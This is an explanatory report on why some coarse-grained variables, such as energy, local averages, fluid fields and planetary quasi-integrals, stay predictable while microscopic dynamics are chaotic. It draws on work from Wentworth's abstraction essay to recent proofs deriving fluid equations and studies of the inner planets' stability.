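# Which Coarse-Grained Variables Stay Predictable When the Microscopic Dynamics Are Chaotic

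## What chaos does to prediction, and what a coarse-grained variable is

A system is chaotic if small differences between two starting states grow exponentially on average. Gases are chaotic, as are the atmosphere and, over millions of years, the motions of the planets. Every forecast starts from a slightly wrong measurement, and in a chaotic system the error grows until the forecast of the detailed state is useless. But some summaries of the state remain easy to forecast. For example, we can forecast the temperature of a sealed, insulated room an hour ahead, even though we can't work out where a given air molecule in it will be one second from now. This report covers which summaries stay predictable, why, and for how long.

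John Wentworth proposed a general answer in a 2021 essay, "Chaos Induces Abstractions". Chaos amplifies any uncertainty an observer has about a system, so most information about its present state becomes useless for predicting its far future. A few quantities remain useful because the dynamics do not amplify errors in them. In a gas, Wentworth's main example, energy is one of these quantities. He calls such a list of quantities an abstraction, a low-dimensional summary of part of the world that contains the information relevant to predicting things far away in space or time. In a set of slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he adds that most human concepts are summaries of this kind and that many different cognitive architectures would arrive at roughly the same ones.

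In the 2021 essay, Wentworth leaves how short the list is as an open empirical question. He also notes that information can be lost without chaos. If someone flips two coins and reveals only whether they match, a listener who knows nothing about one coin learns nothing about the other. When chaos does erase information, more intelligence does not help. In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, tentatively counts some facts about human brains among those that even an arbitrarily intelligent forecaster could not reliably predict.

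### How fast the error grows

The microstate of a system is its complete detailed state, such as the position and velocity of every molecule. Take two microstates a small distance δ apart. In a chaotic system their separation after a time t is roughly δe^(λt), where the growth rate λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. If a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast remains usable for a time

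T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ),

the formula that Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani, in *Complexity Characterizazion of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, take as their starting point. Because of the logarithm, better measurement helps very little. Cutting the initial error to a tenth adds only 2.3 Lyapunov times, however good the measurement already was.

Wentworth's example is a straight line of frictionless billiard balls of radius R, with their centres a distance L apart. A player shoots the first ball at the second with an aim that is off by a tiny angle Δθ, so the first ball is about LΔθ off to the side when it reaches the second. The balls touch when their centres are 2R apart, and the second ball leaves along the line joining the centres, which the miss has tilted by about LΔθ/2R. Each collision therefore multiplies the angular error by about L/2R, and after N collisions the error is about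 (L/2R)^N Δθ.

With a spacing of 30 cm and a radius of 2.9 cm, the factor is about 5.2. Suppose the player's aim is good to 10^-10 radian, the angle that a hair's width fills at a distance of a thousand kilometres. The error still reaches the order of one radian after about 14 collisions. Aim ten times better buys only 1.4 more, and doubling the horizon to 28 collisions would take an aim good to 10^-20 radian. (A stricter calculation subtracts one from the factor, which stretches the 14 collisions to about 16.)

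Errors grow faster for balls scattered over a table, which travel further between collisions and rarely meet head-on. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, estimate that the error grows by a factor of about 70 per collision for balls that roll a metre between hits. Starting from the smallest error δ that quantum mechanics permits, about 5 × 10^-17 m, they find that after some 8 collisions quantum uncertainty determines which ball takes part in the next one. For air molecules, the same estimate gives less than one collision. Outside influences are just as hard to exclude. Palmer (2025), in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will*, cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry in which the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe makes a ball's direction completely uncertain after about 50 collisions.

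Chaos requires more than exponential growth of errors. Under the rule "multiply by 1.1 at every step", errors grow exponentially, but so does the quantity itself, so a forecast that starts 1% off stays 1% off. In typical chaotic systems, the motion also folds back on itself within a limited region, and the error grows to about the size of that region. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) reports no consensus on an exact definition, although scientists usually use a positive Lyapunov exponent as the criterion. The exponent measures the average rate of error growth, and growth at individual steps can differ greatly from it. In one of the entry's examples, an error changes by factors of 4, 3, 1/3, 4 and 2 over five steps, so it doubles per step on average even though it shrinks at the third step.

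### Where the information goes

The billiard balls obey deterministic, reversible laws, so each microstate has exactly one future and one past. Information about the starting state therefore cannot disappear, and it is puzzling that the forecaster ends up ignorant.

A simple example from Gisin's (2018) *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics* shows how this happens. The system's state is a single number x between 0 and 1. At each step x doubles, and if the result is 1 or more, 1 is subtracted. In binary, this shifts every digit after the point one place to the left and drops the first. Let a first digit of 0 stand for rain and 1 for sunshine. The weather 30 steps ahead is then given by the digit 30 places after the first in today's x. A forecaster who has measured the first 30 digits, an accuracy of about one part in a billion, can predict the weather for 29 steps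 but can only guess after that.

Gisin's map is not reversible, since it discards a digit at each step. The baker's map, a reversible relative, keeps the digit by adding a second coordinate, y. At each step, the first digit of x becomes the first digit of y, and the digits already in y move one place down. Suppose the forecaster knows the first 30 digits of both coordinates. After 60 steps, the first 30 digits of x and of y are all digits that nobody measured, and the 60 measured digits are in places 31 to 90 of y. The forecaster knows as much as before, but only about details too fine to see. The large-scale behaviour now depends on later digits of the initial state, which the forecaster doesn't know.

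Whether those far digits had values all along is disputed. Gisin argues that a finite volume of space cannot hold infinitely many digits, so the far ones acquire values only as time passes, and classical physics is not deterministic. *Superluminal Transformations and Indeterminism* (2026) restates the argument and contrasts it with the usual view that the digits already have values and the observer just doesn't know them. Gisin's version makes the same predictions as standard mechanics, so choosing between them does not change the prediction horizon.

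Once the known digits have run out, the forecaster can still quote frequencies, such as rain on half of all days. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, distinguishes two conditions. In the first, the possible states have spread too widely for the forecaster to predict the outcome with the accuracy wanted, though some outcomes may remain likelier than others. In the second, the old measurement no longer affects even the probabilities: the probability that the system is now in region B, given that it was in region A long ago, is practically the same as the probability of B with no measurement at all. Systems that always reach this second condition are called "mixing", like ink stirred into water, and Werndl proposes mixing as the definition of chaos. The second condition is also a natural end point for a forecast, so a variable's prediction horizon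 is how far ahead a forecaster can do better than quote its long-run statistics.

### Coarse-grained variables and their horizons

A coarse-grained variable is a quantity computed from the microstate that discards most of its detail. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) writes it as Z = f(X), where X is the microstate and many microstates give the same Z. Examples are temperature and the number of balls on the left half of a billiard table.

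Discarding detail does not by itself make a variable predictable. The leading digit in Gisin's map is about as coarse as a variable can be, one bit out of infinitely many, yet its horizon is only 29 steps for a forecaster with 30 digits. Other variables stay predictable far longer than the Lyapunov time would suggest. Cecconi and colleagues call the horizon formula "too naive" for realistic systems, partly because it assumes that errors stay infinitesimally small. In their example, a chaotic variable y perturbs a regular variable x, which rotates, with strength ε = 10^-5. An initial error of 10^-10 in y doubles at each step on average and fills y's range after about 33 steps. The formula, applied to the combined system, would give x much the same horizon. The horizon of x is actually of the order of 1/ε², or ten billion steps, because the error in y stops growing once it fills y's range.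 From then on it acts on x like weak random noise whose kicks largely cancel, so the error in x grows only as ε times the square root of the elapsed time.

The rate at which errors grow can thus depend on how large they already are. Cecconi and colleagues show this again with N chaotic units, each influenced by the average of all the others. Errors in that average grow at the fast microscopic rate when they are much smaller than 1/√N, but can grow far more slowly when they are much larger. Depending on the settings, the average fluctuates around a fixed value, cycles regularly, or is chaotic on a slower timescale. Similarly, a fluid's molecules have a Lyapunov exponent of about 10^11 per second, but its visible flow may be regular, or chaotic at a far lower rate.

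### Closure, and three questions about a variable

A set of coarse-grained variables is closed if their future values, or the probabilities of those values, depend only on their present values. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) expresses this as the condition that letting the microstate evolve and then coarse-graining it gives the same result as coarse-graining it first and then applying a large-scale law.

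The Ehrenfest model, a standard toy model in statistical physics, illustrates the condition. A hundred numbered balls lie in two urns, and at each step someone draws a number at random and moves that ball to the other urn. The microstate lists which ball is in which urn. The count of balls in the left urn is a closed variable. If the count is 60, it falls by one with probability 60/100 and otherwise rises by one, whichever 60 balls they are. A coarser variable, which records only whether the left urn holds more than half the balls, is not closed, because the probability that it changes at the next step depends on the exact count. When the left urn holds more than half, that probability is 51% with 51 balls and zero with 90.

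For random processes of this kind, *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) gives the general condition, called strong lumpability. All microstates that share a coarse value must have the same total probability of moving to each other coarse value. When a variable fails this condition, the remedy is to track more variables. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, describe scientists as starting with whatever they can observe and adding variables until the set predicts its own future as well as possible. Good macrostates, on their account, are the ones at which this process stops. Rosas and colleagues use a slightly looser condition, which allows the forecast to use the variable's past as well as its present. It holds when knowing the entire microscopic history would not improve that forecast.

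People often confuse three questions about a coarse-grained variable: whether a forecaster can predict its value, whether only its statistics are predictable, and whether it is closed, meaning that it has laws of its own. The answers can differ for the same variable. Rosas and colleagues point out that pure noise is closed, because nothing helps to predict it, including microscopic detail. The Ehrenfest count is also closed, but after a few hundred steps a forecaster can say little more than that it is probably between 40 and 60. Whether it is odd or even stays predictable forever, because it alternates. The rotating variable x in the example from Cecconi and colleagues is not closed, because knowing y would improve the forecast, but its value is predictable for billions of steps without y.

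A statistic of one variable, such as its average, can itself be another variable. No one can forecast a single coin toss, but *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* notes that the average over a large number of tosses is predictable. In 10,000 tosses, the share of heads falls within one percentage point of a half about 95% of the time. A variable can also be predictable because it carries no information. Shalizi and Moore mention the scheme that lumps every microstate into a single macrostate, so the predicted macrostate is always correct. A useful variable has to take different values in situations that differ in some way that matters.

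Chaos alone does not determine which variables pass these tests. Werndl rejects the proposal that predictability at the large scale combined with unpredictability at the small scale is what distinguishes chaos. The proposal treats a system as predictable at the large scale if it settles into a small region of its possible states, but some chaotic systems never do this, and some non-chaotic ones show the same combination. A particular variable stays predictable because of some further fact about the system, and five mechanisms account for the cases that follow. Conservation leaves a quantity, such as the energy of an isolated system, exactly unchanged, so an error in it never grows. Averaging works because the independent fluctuations of many parts largely cancel in their sum. A slow variable is not conserved, but it changes so much more gradually than the rest of the system that it stays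 close to its present value for many Lyapunov times. In feedback, a process measures how far a variable has strayed from a target and pushes it back. Error correction detects and reverses damage to stored information, using spare copies or repeated checks.

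## A gas in a box: conserved quantities and averages

Consider a gas in a sealed, rigid, insulated box, whose molecules we treat as identical hard spheres that interact only when they touch. Errors in their positions and velocities grow at every collision, as with the billiard balls. This growth doesn't affect the number of molecules N, the volume V or the total energy E. The walls fix V, and N stays constant as long as the box doesn't leak and the molecules don't react. To see why E also stays constant, we have to look at a single collision.

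When spheres i and j touch, let ω be the direction of the line joining their centres, and let a = (v_i − v_j)·ω be the part of their relative velocity that lies along it. The collision changes the velocities to

v_i′ = v_i − aω and v_j′ = v_j + aω.

One sphere gains exactly the momentum that the other loses. The sum of the squared speeds changes by −2a(v_i − v_j)·ω + 2a², which is −2a² + 2a² = 0, so the kinetic energy also stays the same. This holds for every direction ω. Chaos enters through ω, since a small change in where the spheres hit tilts it, which changes how they divide their energy but not the total. A forecaster who knows the energy of the gas to within 1% today will therefore still know it to within 1% after any number of collisions.

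Which quantities are conserved depends partly on the container. A bounce off a wall reverses part of a molecule's momentum, so the total momentum of a gas in a box is not conserved. In a perfectly smooth spherical container, the gas's angular momentum about the centre would be conserved, and a forecaster would have to include it.

Wentworth left open how long such lists are. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact answer for the collisions themselves. It concerns quantities calculated by applying the same function to each molecule's velocity and adding up the results. Collisions always preserve such a quantity only if the function is a combination of a constant, the three velocity components and the squared speed. Collisions therefore preserve only five independent quantities of this kind: the number of molecules,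 the three components of momentum and the kinetic energy.

### The forecast that energy, number and volume allow

After many Lyapunov times the forecaster still knows E, N and V, but the rest of the original measurement has become information about details too fine to see. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, proposed that a forecaster in this position use the probability distribution over microstates that has the largest entropy among all those that agree with what the forecaster knows. The entropy is −Σ p_i ln p_i, where p_i is the probability of microstate i. It measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, so choosing the largest assumes as little as possible beyond the known facts. Jaynes calls this choice the "least biased estimate possible on the given information".

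If the forecaster knows the energy exactly, the rule gives every microstate with that energy the same probability. If the forecaster knows only the average energy, the rule makes p_i proportional to e^(−E_i/kT), where E_i is the energy of microstate i, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperature T is set to match the known average. Each component of a molecule's velocity then follows a bell curve whose width depends on T. For a gas of single atoms, such as argon, E = (3/2)NkT and the pressure is P = NkT/V, so E, N and V determine both the temperature and the pressure. For example, if the atoms in a litre of argon have a total kinetic energy of 152 joules, the forecaster can calculate that the gas is at atmospheric pressure without knowing where any atom is.

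Jaynes held that this forecast is the best one available on the given information, even if experiment contradicts it. On this view, a contradiction shows that the forecaster has left out something relevant, such as another conserved quantity. *Macroscopic Prediction* (Jaynes, 1985) considers how to predict large-scale phenomena in general, including lasers, cyclic chemical reactions and living things. A reader's notes on that work, *An Undergraduate Reading Of*, describe the task as inferring some macroscopic quantities from others when there is too little information to deduce them. They also note that knowing the energy is not enough for solids and organisms, which over human timescales take up far fewer configurations than their energy allows. A key and a lump of the same metal can have the same energy, volume and number of atoms, but the key will still have its shape a year later.

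### Averages over many molecules

Conservation fixes totals for the whole box, but not how many molecules are in a given cubic micrometre or how hard the gas pushes on a square centimetre of wall during the next millisecond. Those quantities stay predictable because they average over very many molecules.

Suppose that each molecule has the same small probability of being in a certain region, independently of the others, and that the region holds n molecules on average. The number in the region then has a standard deviation of √n, which is a fraction 1/√n of the average. A cubic micrometre of ordinary air holds about 2.5 × 10^7 molecules, and their number typically varies by about 0.02%. For a cubic centimetre, with 2.5 × 10^19 molecules, the variation is about 2 parts in 10^10. But a cube 10 nanometres on a side holds only about 25 molecules, and their number typically varies by 20%, so density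 at that scale is a poor variable to forecast, however much is known about the gas as a whole. The pressure on the wall is much steadier when averaged over a square centimetre and a millisecond, because some 3 × 10^20 molecules strike that area in that time, and it varies by less than one part in a billion.

This calculation requires the molecules to be very nearly independent. If the kinetic energies of every pair had a correlation of c, the average over n molecules would fluctuate by about √(1/n + c) times as much as the energy of a single molecule, and that factor never falls below √c. A correlation of one in ten thousand would make the average energy in a cubic centimetre of gas fluctuate by about 1%, tens of millions of times more than if the molecules were independent. Collisions do create correlations, so the accuracy of the calculation depends on how large these become.

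### A gas out of equilibrium

Most real gases are not uniform. One corner may be warmer than another, or a draught may be blowing. Physicists describe such a gas by its density ρ, velocity u and temperature T at each place, each an average over a region that is small compared with the box but still holds many molecules.

These local averages are slow variables, and the reason is local conservation. The energy in a region can change only if energy crosses the region's boundary, and the same goes for momentum and mass. For mass, the law is

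∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρu) = 0,

which means that the density at a place rises only as fast as material flows in. Compare two kinds of irregularity. If more molecules in some region happen to be moving left and right than up and down, no law protects the imbalance, and in ordinary air a few collisions wipe it out in about a nanosecond. Collisions can't wipe out the extra energy in a warm patch. They can only pass it on from molecule to molecule, roughly as in a random walk, and the time this takes grows as the square of the distance. In still air, a temperature difference across ten centimetres lasts for some minutes, during which each molecule collides trillions of times.

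The conservation laws alone do not give a closed set of variables. The momentum law contains averages of products of two velocity components, the energy law contains averages of products of three, and equations for those averages would contain still higher ones. Collisions end this chain by quickly pushing the velocities near each point towards a local Maxwellian, the bell curve with the largest entropy for the local density, velocity and temperature. Once the velocities have this form, ρ, u and T determine all the higher averages, and the equations close. They are then the compressible Euler equations, the standard equations for a fluid without friction. Where conditions vary from place to place, the velocity distribution differs slightly from the Maxwellian, and correcting for the difference adds viscosity and heat conduction, as in the Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations. Even with closed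 equations, long forecasts can fail because the fluid variables are themselves chaotic in a turbulent flow.

### From colliding spheres to fluid equations

Physicists have argued this way since the nineteenth century, but their arguments were not proofs. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked, as part of his sixth problem, for a derivation of the laws of continuous matter from the motion of atoms. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, gave one for a dilute gas of hard spheres.

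They start with N spheres of diameter ε in a box without walls, where a sphere that leaves through one face comes back in through the opposite one. The first step replaces the microstate with the one-particle density n(t, x, v), the share of the spheres that are near position x with a velocity near v at time t. This density obeys the Boltzmann equation,

∂n/∂t + v·∇n = αQ(n, n).

The left side describes free flight. On the right, Q adds the spheres that collisions knock into velocity v and subtracts those they knock out of it, and α sets the collision rate. In the second step, α goes to infinity. Collisions then keep n close to a local Maxwellian, so ρ, u and T are enough to describe it, and these three obey the compressible Euler equations. For a gas that starts close to equilibrium, a version of the same limit on a longer timescale gives the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations.

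In the first step, called the Boltzmann–Grad scaling, the number of spheres N goes to infinity and their diameter ε goes to zero while Nε² stays equal to α. A moving sphere sweeps out a tube whose cross-section is proportional to ε², so it meets about Nε² others per unit of time, and the scaling keeps that rate constant. The share of the box that the spheres fill is proportional to Nε³ = αε, so it shrinks to zero. With α = 1, a million spheres each have a diameter one thousandth of the box's width and together fill about 0.05% of the box, while a trillion spheres fill a thousandth of that share.

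Each sphere's starting position and velocity are drawn at random from a smooth density, independently of the others except that spheres may not overlap. The conclusion is therefore a law of large numbers, in which averages over the spheres come close to the solution of the fluid equations with a probability that approaches one. A few exceptional microstates behave differently. For example, if every velocity is reversed after the gas has evolved for a while, the gas retraces its path because the laws of motion are reversible. Its entropy then falls, whereas under the Boltzmann equation entropy can only rise. Josef Loschmidt raised this objection against Boltzmann in 1876. But the reversed state contains all the correlations that the earlier collisions created, and independent random draws would practically never produce it. Bodineau and colleagues interpret the rise in entropy as a measure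 of the microscopic detail that the one-particle density leaves out.

Correlations also make the proof hard. The Boltzmann equation assumes that two spheres about to collide are independent. (Physicists call this assumption "molecular chaos", which is unrelated to the growth of errors.) Two spheres that have already collided, directly or through a chain of other spheres, are no longer independent, so the assumption fails if they then collide. In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that the equation holds for a small fraction of the average time between a sphere's collisions. Kenig (2026) explains in *On particles and waves* that this is far too short for fluid equations, which appear only when each sphere has collided a great many times.

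Deng and colleagues get past this limit by dividing time into short layers. In each layer they separate the part of the distribution in which the spheres are independent, which closely follows the Boltzmann equation, from a correlated remainder, and they trace only the remainder back through earlier collisions. Two spheres meet again only if one flies off in almost exactly the right direction, so repeat encounters are improbable. However, the number of possible collision histories grows quickly with the number of repeat encounters. Much of the proof consists of algorithms that break these histories into parts to show that the improbability outweighs the growth in their number. An earlier version of the proof dealt with open space, where a fixed group of spheres can collide only a limited number of times before flying apart. In a box there is no such limit, so the 2025 paper needed a new algorithm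 for groups that keep colliding. The proof shows that the joint distribution of a moderate number of spheres differs from that of independent spheres by at most ε^θ, where θ is a positive constant, so the correlations vanish as the spheres shrink.

### What the derivation leaves out

The result holds only while the relevant solution of the Boltzmann equation or the fluid equations stays smooth, and Bodineau and colleagues point out that shock waves violate this condition. The elapsed time multiplied by the collision rate must also stay well below √(ln|ln ε|), which is about 1.8 for ε = 10^-10 and only 2.3 for ε = 10^-100. The theorem therefore describes the limit of ever smaller spheres and guarantees almost nothing about a particular box of air. The time bound comes from the method of proof and is not evidence that the fluid equations fail so soon. Deng and colleagues write that improving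 it seems hard with their methods.

Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, objects to the limit on density. He accepts the mathematics but argues that it does not solve Hilbert's problem, because the share of space that the spheres fill goes to zero. In a liquid the molecules nearly touch, the same ones collide repeatedly, and the assumption of independence breaks down. Gao is right that the theorem does not cover liquids. He also argues that the second step undermines the first, since raising the collision rate without limit would eventually crowd the box. That objection fails because the condition on time also forces α to grow so slowly that αε still goes to zero, and the gas stays dilute throughout. The remaining dispute is over how much Hilbert was asking for. Deng and colleagues claim to have resolved only the part of the problem that goes through Boltzmann's theory,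 and Deng's medal citation, the International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medals 2026* (2026), specifies "rarefied gases".

The restriction is mild for air, whose molecules fill less than a tenth of 1% of the space at room conditions, but it excludes liquid water. The Navier–Stokes equations describe flowing water very well, but the evidence is experimental, supported by the general argument from local conservation. According to Kenig, mathematicians who try to derive fluid equations directly from particles have so far had to add artificial random forces to the particles' motion. The Clay Mathematics Institute, in its award page *Yu Deng*, calls the general problem of deriving macroscopic laws from microscopic models "essentially unsolved". Real molecules also attract and repel one another at a distance. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials*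 (2026) considers forces that vanish beyond a short range, again in a rarefied gas, while Bodineau and colleagues describe the problem for forces with unlimited range as fully open.

### Whether chaos does the work

Neither conservation nor averaging requires a positive Lyapunov exponent, and physicists have long disagreed about what chaos contributes to statistical mechanics. Falasco, Saggiorato and Vulpiani (2014), in *About the role of chaos and coarse graining in Statistical Mechanics*, describe the opposite ends of the range of opinion. Lev Landau and Aleksandr Khinchin held that statistical mechanics works almost entirely because of the large number of particles, while Ilya Prigogine and his school regarded chaos as the basic ingredient.

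A traditional justification of statistical mechanics is that a gas is ergodic, meaning that, given enough time, it visits every part of the set of microstates with its energy, so the average of a quantity over time equals its average over all those microstates. However, Falasco and colleagues estimate that a system of N particles takes a time of about τ(L/l)^(6N) to return to a small region of microstates, where τ is a microscopic time and l/L is the size of the region relative to the whole range in each coordinate. For ten particles and a region one tenth of the range wide in each coordinate, that is 10^60 microscopic times. If each lasts 10^-10 seconds, the return takes 10^50 seconds, while the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

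Khinchin avoided the problem by restricting the choice of variable. He considered only sums over particles, such as the kinetic energy or the pressure, and proved that the time average of such a sum is close to its average over all microstates, except for a small share of starting states. The allowed relative difference and the share of exceptions are both of order N^(−1/4), or about 10^-5 for a cubic centimetre of air. The proof assumes that the particles do not interact, so they never collide and their motion is not chaotic. Peter Mazur and Jan van der Linden later extended the result to particles with short-range forces. Under Khinchin's assumptions, the sum also has nearly the same value in almost every microstate with a given energy, so it makes little difference which of them the gas visits.

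Some non-chaotic systems also behave statistically in other ways. A particle bouncing among round obstacles on a regular grid moves chaotically, and over long times it diffuses, meaning that its typical distance from the start grows as the square root of time. If the obstacles are instead polygons at random positions, the particle still diffuses, even though its Lyapunov exponent is zero and its motion is therefore not chaotic.

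A chain of coupled rotors can match the predictions of statistical mechanics better when it is less chaotic, the opposite of what Prigogine's view would suggest. Statistical mechanics predicts the chain's specific heat, which researchers can also calculate from the energy fluctuations of one section in a simulation. The two values agree perfectly at low energy, where the chain is barely chaotic, but disagree at high energy, where it is chaotic. Falasco and colleagues explain this by where the energy is stored. At low energy, it is in waves that extend along the whole chain, so the energy of any one section mixes contributions from many waves and fluctuates as predicted. At high energy, each rotor spins almost freely and keeps its own energy, so a section's energy hardly fluctuates.

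A defender of chaos can reply that Khinchin's theorem is about typical microstates and doesn't explain how a gas in an unusual state reaches a typical one. Suppose that molecules in a rectangular box pass through each other without interacting, and that they all start with the same speed but in different directions. They soon spread evenly through the box, but every molecule keeps its speed forever, so the velocities never approach a bell curve. Each molecule's energy is conserved separately, and a forecaster has to keep track of N energies instead of one. Collisions let molecules exchange energy, so that only the total is conserved. Mixing, which Werndl proposes as the definition of chaos, is enough to make a spread of starting states settle into the equilibrium distribution. Falasco and colleagues accept this, and their own case against chaos concerns gases already in equilibrium. The theorem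 of Deng and colleagues does cover the approach to equilibrium. The key estimate in its proof is of how rare repeat encounters are, and it doesn't use a Lyapunov exponent. But the spheres are still chaotic, so the theorem can't be used to work out what would happen without chaos.

A positive Lyapunov exponent is not enough to shorten the list, however. In the 1950s Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam simulated a chain of masses joined by slightly nonlinear springs. They put all the energy into the longest wave the chain could carry and expected it to spread evenly over all the waves. Falasco and colleagues repeat the experiment with 32 masses. At an energy of 1.2 units per mass the energy spreads evenly, but at 0.07 it stays concentrated in a few waves, although the Lyapunov exponent is positive in both cases. They attribute the concentration to the Kolmogorov-Arnold-Moser theorem,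 under which a weak enough disturbance only slightly deforms most of a system's regular motions. A forecaster who knew only the low-energy chain's total energy and applied Jaynes's rule would predict equal energy in every wave, and that prediction would be wrong for the whole simulation.

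## The inner planets: slow variables without a conservation law

The orbits of Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars are chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. Yet Mercury's orbit has only about a 1% chance of becoming unstable in the next 5 billion years, even though that is a thousand Lyapunov times. In *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System*, Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar (2023) try to explain why the orbits are likely to stay stable for so much longer than the Lyapunov time. They estimate Mercury's half-life, the time by which the chance of instability reaches one half, at 30 to 40 billion years.

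Conservation laws can't explain the inner planets' stability. The Solar System's total energy and angular momentum stay constant, but the four inner planets hold only about 3% of the planets' orbital energy and less than 0.2% of their angular momentum. Instability begins when Mercury's eccentricity, which is 0 for a circular orbit and approaches 1 for a very elongated one, rises from its present 0.2 to about 0.7. Mercury can then collide with Venus or the Sun. If the size of the orbit stays the same, this rise doesn't change Mercury's orbital energy and changes its angular momentum by only about 1/80,000 of Jupiter's, so the conservation laws easily allow it.

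### Planets as rings

Mogavero and colleagues averaged over the planets' motion around their orbits, using a method that goes back to Gauss. The method replaces each planet with a ring by spreading its mass along its orbit in proportion to the time it spends at each point. The rings pull on one another and slowly change shape and tilt, but their sizes stay fixed. Each ring's long axis and the direction of its tilt also turn. For the inner planets, one turn takes roughly 70,000 to 250,000 years.

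The outer planets move so regularly that the model prescribes their motion as a sum of oscillations with constant frequencies. Each inner planet has two degrees of freedom. One combines its eccentricity with the direction of its long axis, and the other combines its inclination with the direction of its tilt. The four inner planets together have 8 degrees of freedom, described by 16 numbers. Because the outer planets act on these numbers from outside, the model has no exactly conserved quantity. It still reproduces the Lyapunov time and the statistics of Mercury's high eccentricities over 5 billion years.

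Most of the calculations used an even simpler version of the equations, which keeps only terms up to the fourth power in the eccentricities and inclinations. A run of 5 billion years took a few minutes, compared with about a month for a simulation of the planets themselves. This version is about as chaotic as the full one but more stable. It takes about 15 billion years to reach a 1% chance of instability, compared with 5 billion years when the sixth-power terms are added.

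### Eight growth rates instead of one

The Lyapunov time describes only the fastest-growing error. A small error in 16 numbers can point in 16 independent directions, each with its own growth rate, and these rates together form the Lyapunov spectrum. To compute it, Mogavero and colleagues tracked 16 small errors alongside each solution. Over time, all 16 would turn towards the fastest-growing direction, so the program repeatedly reset them to be perpendicular to one another.

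They did this for 150 solutions with almost identical starting points, over 10 billion years. The rates come in pairs of opposite sign, so eight are positive. Their timescales range from about 5 million to about 500 million years.

An exactly conserved quantity would produce a pair of rates equal to zero. None of the rates here is zero, but some are so much smaller than the largest that there must be nearly conserved quantities. The spectrum doesn't show what these quantities are, so the researchers had to look at where the chaos comes from to identify them.

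### Thirty resonances and what they leave alone

Let g₁ to g₄ be the rates at which the long axes turn, numbered outward from Mercury, and s₁ to s₄ the rates for the tilts. (Strictly, each rate belongs to an oscillation that all four planets share but one dominates.) The g's are positive and the s's are negative, because the tilts turn backwards. In arcseconds per year, and to a first approximation,

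g₁ − g₂ + s₁ − s₂ = 5.87 − 7.46 − 5.21 + 6.59 = −0.21.

When such a combination is close to zero, the planets are in resonance. Pulls that normally cancel within a few hundred thousand years then act in the same direction for millions of years. Chaos arises where several resonances interact. Mogavero and colleagues used computer algebra to find the resonances that occur along one 5-billion-year solution and rank them by strength. The strengths of the top-ranked resonances match the largest Lyapunov exponent.

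The next step is to see what a resonance can change. Each tilt rate has an inclination action Ψ, which for small tilts is roughly

Ψ ≈ ½ m √(GMa) i²,

where m is the planet's mass, M the Sun's mass, G the gravitational constant, a the size of the orbit and i its inclination in radians. Each g similarly has an eccentricity action X. A resonance changes every action in proportion to the whole number in front of its frequency. In the example above, s₁ has +1 and s₂ has −1, so whatever Ψ₁ gains, Ψ₂ loses.

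In all of the 30 strongest resonances, the numbers in front of s₁ to s₄ add up to zero. None of them can therefore change the sum

C_inc = Ψ₁ + Ψ₂ + Ψ₃ + Ψ₄.

Mogavero and colleagues call such a sum a quasi-integral, a quantity that only the weaker resonances change. Mercury's orbit can tilt further, but mostly as the other three orbits tilt less.

The signs of the frequencies help to explain why this works. A simple resonance could turn inclination into eccentricity only if a combination such as 2g₁ − s₁ − s₂ were close to zero, but this one equals 11.74 + 5.21 + 6.59, or about 23.5. Only more complicated combinations can be close to zero and also allow the exchange, and their resonances are usually weak.

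The 30 resonances have two more symmetries. The only outer-planet frequency in them is Jupiter's rate g₅. In a frame that turns at this rate, the relevant part of Jupiter's pull is constant, so the energy in that frame is a quasi-integral. This energy is E = H + g₅ Σ(X_i + Ψ_i), where H is the energy function of the averaged model and the sum runs over the four inner planets.

Mogavero and colleagues found the remaining symmetry by linear algebra. They wrote the whole numbers from the 30 resonances as the rows of a table with eight columns, one per action. The 30 rows fill only six of the eight dimensions, though even a dozen might be expected to fill all eight and leave nothing conserved. One of the two unfilled dimensions gives C_inc. The other gives Ψ₃ + Ψ₄ − X₃ − X₄, which involves only Earth and Mars and reflects their partial separation from Mercury and Venus. The researchers add this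 quantity to C_inc and work with the sum, which they call C₂.

Together these quantities can limit the orbits' inclinations and eccentricities. Because no action can be negative, a fixed C_inc puts an upper limit on each inclination action. With the inclinations limited, a fixed E also limits the eccentricities, at least in the linear approximation. This limit is loosest for Mercury's eccentricity action, which has the smallest coefficient in E.

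### Checking that the variables are slow

Mogavero and colleagues chose the quasi-integrals by studying the resonance list, which came from a single solution. They therefore looked for slow variables again with principal component analysis, a statistical method that uses no information about resonances. It finds which combinations of the eight actions vary most and least over time. After smoothing out oscillations with periods shorter than about a million years, they kept the three combinations that varied least and compared them with the three quasi-integrals.

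Each set of three spans a three-dimensional subspace of the eight-dimensional space of actions. The median distance between the two subspaces was about 0.26 over 10,800 solutions, on a scale where 0 means they coincide and 1 means they are perpendicular. Two random subspaces are more than 0.6 apart 99.3% of the time. The match was worse in some rare solutions, for example when a quasi-integral kept drifting in one direction or a normally fast variable barely fluctuated for a billion years.

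This shows that the quasi-integrals are slow, but not that they keep Mercury's orbit stable. To test whether they do, the researchers removed every term involving an outer-planet frequency other than g₅. The largest Lyapunov exponents changed little, but the quasi-integrals drifted much more slowly. In the fourth-power model, the time to reach a 1% chance of instability rose from about 15 billion years to more than 100 billion. With sixth-power terms included, it rose from 5 billion to about 20 billion.

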